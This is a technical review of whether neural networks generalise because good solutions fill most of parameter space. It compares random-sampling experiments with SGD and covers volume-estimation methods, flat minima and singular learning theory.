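Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it with guess and check, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With few training examples, the networks they found had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD. They also used Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the fit, without computing a gradient. The paper's slides extend this comparison to ten classes and 100 to 1,000 examples. The Pattern Search results are good evidence that networks can generalise without gradients, but weaker evidence about the volume hypothesis, because the method still moves step by step towards a better fit and its result can depend on the loss landscape along its path.

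Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. In their main test, they used each method to collect 2,000 small convolutional networks (LeNets) that fitted 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 82.8 per cent for guess and check and 83.6 per cent for SGD, which agrees with the earlier result. When they started SGD from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, its accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because the scale of the weights does not affect the labels this ReLU network assigns.

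Large initial weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the other, and each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.45 for m = 0.2 but about 2 × 10^-9 for m = 20. A network with large weights therefore almost stops learning once it classifies every training image correctly, even if some images lie very close to the boundary between the classes. Peleg and Hein concluded that the earlier study had compared random networks with networks whose SGD training stopped too early.

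Guess and check accepts the first network that fits, so early stopping is arguably the fairer comparison. Peleg and Hein therefore examined properly initialised SGD after a single pass through the data, when its networks lay about as close to the boundary as the random ones. At equal distances, the SGD networks still had higher test accuracy. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted every training image. Further training improved almost all of them, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the usual way. With 16 training images, then, the solutions that SGD tends to find fill only a small part of the fitting volume. The typical random solution still gets five out of six test images right, far better than chance.

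The second criticism concerns how Chiang et al. measured the quality of a fit. Raw loss is not useful for comparing ReLU networks that fit perfectly, because scaling up the weights reduces the loss without changing any predicted label. Chiang et al. therefore divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight sizes (each the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights), recomputed the loss, and compared networks within narrow bands of this normalised loss. Within a band, wider random networks had higher accuracy. Chiang et al. took this as evidence that width increases the volume of good solutions.

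Peleg and Hein point out that this normalisation treats wide networks differently. A layer that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a weight size of 10, and one that does the same for 400 numbers has a weight size of 20, although neither enlarges its input. They instead divided the output by its steepest slope at any of the training or test images. The trend then reversed, and wider random networks had lower accuracy within a band. Because the trend depended on the normalisation, they based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy.

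They measured this for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, using pairs of classes from MNIST with up to 32 training images and from CIFAR-10 with up to 24. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but made almost no difference to those of guess and check or to the probability that a random network fits. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they caution that depth may well help when there is more data. They also found that their narrowest network could generalise well when trained on 400 images, so good settings of its weights evidently exist, although SGD does not find them from a few dozen images.

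### Measuring volume without drawing fitting networks

Physicists have long had methods for measuring volumes far too small to hit by chance. The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, takes a random walk through all possible states of a system, but favours kinds of state it has visited less often. Suppose a million weight settings belong to kind X and a thousand to kind Y. An ordinary random walk would spend 99.9 per cent of its time in X. The Wang-Landau walk keeps an estimate of each kind's volume, raises it at every visit and makes moves into kinds with high estimates less likely. The visits even out only when the estimate for X is a thousand times the estimate for Y, which is the true ratio of their volumes.

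Physicists call such a count, taken at every value of a measured quantity, the density of states, and its logarithm the entropy. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the method on a small fully connected network that had to separate points arranged in a spiral. Among networks that fitted the training points, those with very high test accuracy occupied the largest volume, and this accuracy rose as the network got deeper.

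Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to larger problems, including classification and predicting numerical values. Their version of the algorithm treats weights like moving particles, which lets it work with continuous weights. According to the paper's journal version (2026), the networks with the most volume at low training loss generally did better on new data than those that SGD found. This is a stronger result than the volume hypothesis needs, since it puts typical fitting networks ahead of trained ones. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* notes that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough.

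Two later studies applied the method to grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports an even larger advantage for high-volume networks there. The paper also introduces an experimental optimiser based on the Wang-Landau method, which removed the delay before generalisation and found generalising solutions with large weights. Such solutions therefore exist outside the region of small weights, but this result does not show how much volume they fill under the usual starting distribution.

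*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled from the high-volume region with networks trained by the optimiser AdamW, all of which had already generalised on remainder arithmetic. After both groups were made to memorise new, noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 per cent. The sampled networks also used more independent directions in their weight matrices. At least on this type of task, networks with equal test scores can therefore come from regions of different volume, so a match in accuracy alone does not prove that an optimiser samples fairly.

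### Ten classes and up to 600 images

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used much more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko, tests whether the amount of data explains their opposite results. It covers the range in between, with 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among ten classes.

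In these networks every weight is either −1 or 1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. The base model has one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 versions of it, and volume is simply a count. The deeper model has an extra convolutional layer and the wider one has twice as many units in its hidden layer. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that get A training images and Q test images right. The walk estimates it as follows:

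1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new network's accuracy on the training and test images.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(old)/g(new), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72.
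5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue.
6. Stop when f is so close to 1 that a visit changes the estimate by less than 0.001 per cent.

Pakman and colleagues used the test images only to sort the networks, as in the 2021 study. To save time, they restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a range of about 10 percentage points. They divided this range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and occasionally swapped networks between neighbouring walks. Even so, each run with 300 or 600 images took 274 to 645 hours.

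The number of networks without training errors peaks sharply at one level of test accuracy, so a network drawn at random until it fits would almost certainly score near that level. Pakman and colleagues compared this level with the accuracy of the same networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the images in every step, and by SGD with small batches. The table shows how many percentage points higher the trained networks scored.

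| Data and network | Full batch, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
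| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Gradient training's lead shrank in all twelve cases between 30 and 300 images, and in eight of them between 300 and 600. It grew for the deeper MNIST network with both training methods, and for SGD with the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. The SGD increases were at most 1.1 points, well within the reported uncertainty, and the 4.3-point increase for full-batch training could also be noise. At 600 images, gradient training still led in all twelve cases, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

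Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. With 30 images, very different networks fit, and SGD finds unusually good ones. With more images, the accuracies of the networks that fit cluster more tightly and closer to SGD's. This agrees with the 2021 study, in which SGD and the posterior also became more alike with more training data.

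The trend is less clear if we compare the ratio of the two methods' error rates instead of the gap in percentage points. On MNIST with 30 images, the base network misclassified 71.5 per cent of test images when drawn at random and 41.3 per cent after full-batch training, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 images, the error rates were 25.0 and 11.5 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio also rose for the other two MNIST networks with full-batch training, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in points has to shrink as both methods approach perfect accuracy, which may explain some of the trend.

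The comparison also depends on how well the gradient methods work with binary weights. Pakman and colleagues trained the networks with BinaryConnect, which adjusts continuous weights but runs the network with binary versions of them. On the base MNIST network with 600 images, full-batch training led the random networks by 13.5 points, while SGD led by only 6.7, so the training method mattered as much as a large change in the amount of data. A better method might widen the gap again. The study makes the amount of data a plausible reason for the conflicting results, but its random networks never matched the trained ones, whereas those of Yang and colleagues outperformed them. Continuous weights or different tasks may explain the rest.

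Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume can be a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, so "good solutions fill most of the volume" comes close to restating the fact to be explained. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which one can define without test data. This seems right, but the volumes are still worth measuring, because they show whether the bias is strong enough to make networks generalise without SGD.

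### Why a narrow target makes good networks common

Networks drawn at random until they fit the training data provably generalise for some targets. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a narrow network produced the labels without error and that the learner draws wider networks of the same depth. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The activation function must output zero for an input of zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

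The proof has two parts. Let p be the probability that a random wide network computes exactly the same function as the narrow target. Guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws before it hits a network that fits, because hitting the target's function would end the search. In effect it picks from a list of about 1/p functions that existed before the data, so the bound for finite lists applies. To keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it's enough to have

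N = [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

training examples. The PAC-Bayes bound in its usual form limits the average error over the posterior, while this result covers the single network that guess and check returns.

The remaining task is to show that p is not too small, and redundancy makes this possible. Take a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and no thresholds, whose weights have 16 possible values. Suppose the target needs only 5 hidden units. The wide network certainly computes the target's function if:

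- its first five hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the target's, which fixes 505 weights;
- the outgoing weights of the other 995 units are all zero.

The 99,500 incoming weights of the idle units can have any values, because those units don't affect the output. Only the other 1,500 of the 101,000 weights matter, so p is at least 16^-1,500, or 2^-6,000. About 42,000 examples are then enough for an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whereas a bound that counted all the weights would require 2.8 million. If we knew the target's width and searched only among networks of that width, we would need about 14,000, so random drawing gives most of the benefit of a narrow network without our having to know the width.

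Extra width still increases the number of examples needed. Doubling the hidden layer to 2,000 units raises it to about 69,000, because another thousand outgoing weights have to be zero. In deeper networks, the increase depends on the architecture. Suppose neighbouring layers have 1,000 units each and the target's have 10. In a plain network, the ten units that copy the target must have the right weight for each of their 1,000 inputs, which with their thresholds fixes about 10,000 weights per layer. If each unit also has its own multiplier, as in networks with certain kinds of normalisation, a zero multiplier and a zero threshold switch an idle unit off, so only about 2,100 weights per layer are fixed.

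Buzaglo and colleagues also show that networks that fit the training data but generalise badly become exponentially rare as the data accumulate. In the example with 1,000 hidden units, given 50,000 training examples, networks with an error above 10 per cent would almost always make up less than one part in 10^60 of the fitting volume. This is the strictest form of the volume hypothesis, but it holds only if the narrow target exists.

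For real data, nobody knows whether such a target exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for the bound to match the errors of two standard image networks on ImageNet. For an 18-layer network with 30 per cent error, the target would need to be one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights, and for a 50-layer network with 25 per cent error, one twentieth as wide, with about 159,000. They note that ordinary training might fail to find such a network even if it existed. They also extend the theorem to targets that make some mistakes, which is more realistic because no known network labels such data perfectly.

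The theorem does not contradict Peleg and Hein. At an error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the term 3 ln(2/δ)/ε alone comes to 111 examples, so the theorem does not guarantee that accuracy from 16 images for any target. It also does not compare random networks with SGD, which might need far fewer examples than the bound requires.

### When width hurts and depth helps

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They study a simplified problem, the recovery of a hidden table of numbers from too few measurements. Recovery is possible because the table has low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns generate all its rows. If a two-by-two table has rank one and we know three of its entries,

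| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | ? |

then the second row must be twice the first, so the missing entry is 4. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear activation between them. The number of matrices is the network's depth, and the size of the inner matrices is its width. Guess and check accepts a random product once it matches the measurements to within a fixed tolerance.

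Their theorem on width covers activations for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, such as tanh or no activation at all. As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a single random network and ignoring the data. In a very wide network, the entries of the random table behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing three entries doesn't help predict the fourth. If the weights are drawn from bell curves, the benefit of the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width.

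Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about gradient descent on the same problem. In two-layer networks without activations, gradient descent from small random weights almost always recovers the table, however wide the network is. As far as they know, this is the first proven case in which a network needs gradient descent to generalise.

Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply from layer to layer. If every layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, the ratio after ten layers would be about 1,000 to 1. The product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one. For tables of rank one, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability that guess and check fits but fails to generalise shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. The proof requires a network without activation functions,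 rescaled so that the product has a fixed size, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank tables.

Experiments with five-by-five tables of rank one and 15 measurements confirmed both effects. Random networks generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased, including with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that the theorems don't cover. The experiments left out ReLU itself because it sets so many entries to zero that guess and check would have taken too long.

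These results are also consistent with Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem for narrow targets. A table of rank one is about as narrow as a target can be, but the theorem's guarantee weakens as the network gets wider, and 15 measurements are too few to offset thousands of idle units. The theorem on width is a poor guide to image recognition, however, because it depends on test cases that, to a wide network, have nothing in common with the training cases, whereas a new photograph of a cat resembles earlier ones. Gaussian processes do far better than chance on CIFAR-10, which would be impossible if the training images carried no information about the test images. Alexander and colleagues also note that the tolerance is fixed in their theorem, so a stricter tolerance at each width might change the result.

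Across all these studies, there is no consistent effect of size on random fitting networks:

| Study | Problem | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang et al. | Two classes, few images | Better, within bands of normalised loss | – |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | Little change | Worse |
| Ge Zhang | Points on a spiral | – | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, 30 to 600 images | Slightly better in most cases | Mixed |
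| Alexander and colleagues | Low-rank tables | Worse | Better |

The results for depth may differ because depth changes which functions are probable, and whether this helps depends on the target. In the matrix problem, a deep network almost always produces tables close to rank one, which is ideal when the hidden table has rank one but would presumably do harm if it had rank three. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, deeper networks were less likely to fit the training images, so the added layers seem to have shifted the prior away from functions that match the labels.

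### Deep networks with continuous weights

The argument for narrow targets requires idle units whose outgoing weights are exactly zero. If weights can take any value in a range, the probability of drawing such units is zero, as is the probability of copying the target exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues addressed this only for two-layer networks, by assuming that the data lie at least a minimum distance from the target's decision boundaries. For generic data, they found that this distance is close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result is no better than the one for rounded weights.

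Madhow and Wang cover ReLU networks of any depth with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. They assume that a network of width w and depth d approximates the target closely, and they let the learner draw a network of larger width W, with depth D at least as large as d, until its outputs are within a small tolerance of the training values. Their proof in *Deep lifts* replaces exact copies with regions of positive volume:

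- The weights of the units that copy the target may vary within a short interval around the correct values.
- The idle units get strongly negative thresholds and very small weights from the copying units, so that ReLU sets their outputs to zero.
- All weights that lead out of idle units can have any value, because they only ever multiply zeros.

In a layer of 1,000 units with a target of width 10, 990,000 of the million weights belong to the last group. Networks near the target therefore fill a comparatively large volume, while the volume of networks with large errors shrinks exponentially with the number of examples n, because such networks rarely fit. Apart from constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs on which the learner misses by more than the tolerance is at most

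w × d × W × D / n

For a target of width 10 and depth 3 inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The factor d appears because small deviations in one layer can grow in the next, so a deep target may require very short intervals. Some deep targets are more stable, so the bound for them is tighter.

Madhow and Wang also allow m of the training examples to have wrong values. A random network must fit these too, which the narrow target alone cannot do. In the proof, they attach a small extra network to the target that produces a spike at each of these m examples and leaves the output unchanged almost everywhere else. They use it only to show that the fitting volume cannot be too small, and they don't expect random networks to contain anything like it. The theorem requires a larger range of weights and some spare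 width, and the product in the bound becomes W × (wD + m) × d.

Of these theorems, only this one covers deep networks with continuous weights and corrupted values, but its bound is weak. If a fixed share of the values is wrong, the bound on the error is at least W times that share. With 1,000 units per layer and 1 per cent of the values corrupted, the bound is at least 10, so it guarantees nothing. Yet the posterior samples in the 2021 study generalised well even with a fifth of the MNIST training labels randomised.

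## Flat and degenerate regions of parameter space as short descriptions

The theorems on random networks depend on idle weights, which can take any value without affecting the output. Similarly, many weights in a trained network can change a little, and some can change a lot, before the loss rises noticeably. The more a weight can change, the fewer digits it needs, so measuring how much the weights can change gives a description length for the network. Researchers can estimate this length for networks far too large for guess and check.

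### Coarse weights need fewer bits

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the loss. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) call a minimum flat if a large region of weights around it has similarly small loss. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one, so they take fewer bits to describe. The paper also presents a training algorithm that searches for flat minima.

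Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, the loss rises by cw² when the weight is off by w, and we accept a rise of 0.01. If c is 1, the weight may be off by 0.1 in either direction. This interval covers a tenth of the range, so specifying it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If c is 100, the weight may be off by only 0.01, and specifying the interval takes about 6.6 bits. With 1,000 such weights, the flatter minimum takes about 3,300 fewer bits to describe.

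The reasoning is close to Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument, in which weights that the data do not constrain add nothing to the description length. Hinton and van Camp measured this freedom against an explicit prior over the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not need to choose a prior, but without one there is no fixed scale for judging how roughly a weight has been specified.

### The rescaling objection

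Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. The rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by v. If the input 1 should give the output 1, the squared error for positive weights is (vw − 1)², which is zero whenever vw = 1. The steepest curvature at these minima is 2(v² + w²). It is 4 at w = 1 and v = 1, about 200 at w = 10 and v = 0.1, and about 20,000 at w = 100 and v = 0.01. All three networks compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives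 a similar result for multilayer networks without activation functions.

One response is to design a measure of flatness that rescaling cannot change, as *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) does with a PAC-Bayes argument. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the contradiction to the original justification for flat minima, which rests on relative entropy. Unlike flatness, relative entropy stays the same under a change of units, but it can still change if the weights are rescaled while the prior stays fixed.

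The prior probability P(f) avoids the objection because it counts every rescaled version of the weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling the weights destroyed the correlation between flatness and test error, while log P(f) still correlated robustly with test error. Some variants of SGD also weakened the correlation with flatness. The paper describes flatness as an imperfect local measure of the volume that P(f) captures.

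Measuring the volume around one set of weights only partly avoids the rescaling objection. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give a two-weight example in which rescaling leaves this local volume unchanged, because one direction stretches as much as the other shrinks. But with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the first ten and halving the last multiplies the volume by 2⁹, or 512. Measuring the volume under a Gaussian prior keeps it finite, but it still depends on which rescaled version of the network is used. This may matter less in practice, because *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* also found that an artificially rescaled network soon returns to a typical flatness if training continues.

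### How quickly the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with redundant parameters, uses a different property of the region around a minimum. Instead of its size at one tolerance, the theory considers how fast it shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. If the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, then for small ε

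V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number known as the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. Four losses with two weights between −1 and 1 show how this works:

| Excess loss | Shape of the region | Volume for small ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | strip | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
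| w₁²w₂² | cross along both axes | about 2√ε ln(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁⁴ | wider strip | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |

For the first loss, both weights have to be close to zero, within a disc of radius √ε, so the area is proportional to ε. For the second, w₂ is free and only the width of the strip shrinks, in proportion to √ε. Making the tolerance ε 100 times stricter therefore reduces the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth.

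A minimum that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, which have this property everywhere. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many different weights give the same function, and their λ can be far below d/2.

Ordinary flatness affects only the constant c. If the loss is 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, so describing a point in it takes ln 10, or 2.3, more nats. This increase is the same at every tolerance, whereas the reduction from a free direction grows as the tolerance gets stricter. With n training examples the appropriate tolerance is about 1/n, so the main term in the description length is λ ln n. For a million examples, this is 13.8 nats for w₁² + w₂² and 6.9 nats for w₁² alone.

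Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network multiplies small volumes by a constant, so it changes c but not the learning coefficient λ. Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore does not apply to λ, but only because λ leaves out the constant, which can be large in a network with millions of weights.

### A message whose length depends on volume

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned the learning coefficient into a code length. Their two-part code works as follows:

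1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a bounded set of possible weights and a tolerance ε.
2. They draw up the same finite list of networks, chosen so that every network the architecture can express is within ε of one on the list. The distance is the relative entropy between the networks' predictions.
3. They give each network on the list a code word of length ln(total volume / volume within tolerance).
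4. The sender finds the network that fits the data best and transmits the code word of the nearest network on the list.
5. The sender then transmits the data, encoded with that network's predictions.

The length of a region's code word is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is its share of weight space. A network whose region fills a thousandth of the space therefore takes 6.9 nats to describe.

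A stricter tolerance ε makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. Naming the network takes about λ ln(1/ε) nats, and using it instead of the best network adds at most about ε nats per example, or nε in total. The sum nε + λ ln(1/ε) is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the tolerance should shrink in proportion to 1/n. A finer list would be wasteful, because n examples determine the best network only to within about 1/n.

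With this choice, Urdshals and colleagues prove that the message exceeds the ideal length by

R_n = λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + O(1)

Here R_n is the redundancy, the extra length compared with a code that uses the true distribution of the data, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. For a regular model with d weights, the leading term is (d/2) ln n. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call independence a severe assumption for language, though treating each block of training text as one example makes it more reasonable.

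The formula also describes how the best compromise changes with the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 but loses 0.01 nats per example, and a complex one has λ = 50 and no such loss. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives 100 + 92 = 192 nats for the simple solution and 461 for the complex one. With 100,000, the totals are 1,115 and 576 nats. The complex solution becomes the better one at about 43,000 examples. Singular learning theory treats such switches as phase transitions, like the freezing of water.

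### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether networks with a larger learning coefficient are harder to compress in practice. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at training checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000. Their main compression method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of equally spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

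They could not calculate λ exactly, so they estimated it with a simulation that starts from the trained weights. The simulation takes noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps it close to those weights, and records the average rise in loss. Near an ordinary minimum, each curved direction adds the same amount to the estimate, however steep it is, and each direction along which the loss stays constant adds nothing.

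The number of levels rose with the estimated λ. Over large parts of training, straight lines fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Other tolerances gave similar curves. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a mostly similar trend, but for the largest model the trend levelled off late in training. Checkpoints with a higher λ also generally tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for all weights. Removing attention heads at random gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

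The fits do not quite match the theory, however. If the rounding grid has a spacing of h in each of d directions, each cell of the grid has a volume of h^d. Setting this equal to the volume within tolerance, and leaving out constants, gives

log₂(number of levels) ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

The formula predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels increases linearly with λ, but the reported fits use the number itself. The high R² does not show which relationship is right, because a straight line fitted to an exponential curve has an R² of about 0.99 if the curve doubles over the range, and about 0.97 if it quadruples. The fits also exclude some checkpoints.

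The derivation has another gap, which Urdshals and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling the argument less formal. A grid cell can have the right volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. For the loss w₁² with a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula allows a spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.05, which raises the loss by 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. An equally spaced grid must be fine enough for the steepest direction, so it cannot take full advantage of directions that leave the loss unchanged.

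The estimates of λ are also uncertain. Urdshals and colleagues report values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters and call these values unrealistic. With λ = 300 and 100 million blocks of text, λ ln n is about 5,500 nats, or one kilobyte, which is far too little to describe a language model. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a factor that the researchers set to 30, so an estimate of 100 corresponds to a rise of 3.3. A rise that large means the simulation is too far from the minimum to measure the small tolerances that the theory covers. The researchers therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

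Even that comparison is only weak evidence for the formula, because in most of the models both the estimated λ and the number of levels needed rise steadily during training. Any two quantities that grow during training would correlate, and the paper notes that plotting the number of levels against training steps gives similar curves. The test does support the claim that trained networks become harder to compress as their estimated λ rises.

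### Measuring the volume around one trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a volume directly instead of the rate at which it shrinks. Their "local volume" is the probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution land near a trained network's weights and behave almost identically. Their usual test for this was whether the average relative entropy between the two networks' predictions was below 0.01 nats. They also counted only weights connected to the trained network's weights by a straight line along which the relative entropy stays below the threshold.

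The method, which builds on work by Huang and colleagues, picks a random direction, finds the distance at which the model's behaviour changes too much, and repeats this for many directions. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of distance, so the directions with the longest distances account for most of the volume. For a model with 31 million weights, increasing the distance by 1 per cent multiplies the volume by about 10^134,000. Nearly all of the volume can lie in a few directions along a narrow valley, which random sampling will almost certainly miss.

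Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled flat directions more often and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. They found these directions using information that the optimiser Adam already collects during training. The method rarely overestimates the volume by much, so they treat higher estimates as more accurate. The change raised the estimates well beyond what taking more random samples could have achieved, but it remains unclear how close they are to the true volume.

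For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated volume was one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight directly. Either the method still greatly underestimates the volume, or many trained weights have grown far beyond the range of the starting distribution and so take many bits to encode under this prior. The available measures of complexity also differ widely, since the values of λ reported for the Pythia models suggest code lengths of around a kilobyte.

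The estimates also showed no sign of degeneracy. As Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε, the volume scaled with an exponent of about d/2, as it would for a regular model. They suggest this could be because they used relative entropy instead of training loss, or because the bell-curve prior limits the volume along free directions. The sampling method may also contribute, since almost every random direction has a component along a steep one, which makes the measured distance shrink like √ε even when most directions are free.

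The method is more convincing as a way to compare similar networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but generalised badly. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as one would expect if networks that generalise badly take more bits to describe. This held even when they measured volume only on training images that both networks labelled equally well. For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around step 30,000, when the loss on ordinary new images and the loss on the poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poisoning at first only slowed the network's learning and later made it overfit.

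Local volume fell during training as the image network and the Pythia model learned useful things. A smaller volume therefore indicates that a network contains more information, which can be either general patterns or memorised mistakes. Local volume can help predict which network generalises better only when the networks fit the same data about equally well.

Scherlis and Belrose also think that training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. In a bowl-shaped region, gradient descent moves down steep directions exponentially faster than down shallow ones, so the final weights do not follow the posterior distribution. They endorse the weaker claim that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume, however the final weights are distributed within it. This would be enough for the explanation based on the prior as long as all the weight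 settings in a region give nearly the same function.

### Sharp minima that generalise better

Fan and colleagues found the clearest case of a flatter minimum generalising worse. They trained the same network on different amounts of data and measured the volumes of all the resulting minima using only a small training set. On MNIST, a simple network trained on 60 images classified 67.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and one trained on all 60,000 classified 97.7 per cent correctly. Both fitted the 60 images, but the low-loss volume around the network trained on only those 60 was much larger.

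On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training at each dataset size found a minimum with a larger volume than the better minima found with more data. The volume hypothesis can explain this, because the better solutions exist even when data are scarce but occupy too little of parameter space for training to find them. More data shrink the large, mediocre regions until the better ones are relatively large. The two-part code leads to a similar expectation, since a network with a longer description shortens the total code only when there are enough examples for its better fit to make up for the extra length.

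In the image tasks, the region shrank in a regular pattern as the training data increased. In the simple MNIST network, ten times as much data reduced the longest distance to the region's edge by about a third. For 100,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10^18,000. Incorrectly labelled examples reduced the volume more than the same number of correct ones, and even 3 per cent of extra mislabelled data had a noticeable effect. Most sharp minima therefore seem to generalise badly, although the minima that generalise best are also sharp.

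Among networks trained on the same data, flatter minima still generalised better. Training with small batches led to minima with larger volumes and better test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood instead of the loss at a single point. Many earlier studies of flatness also compared networks trained on the same data, which explains why they reached a more favourable conclusion.

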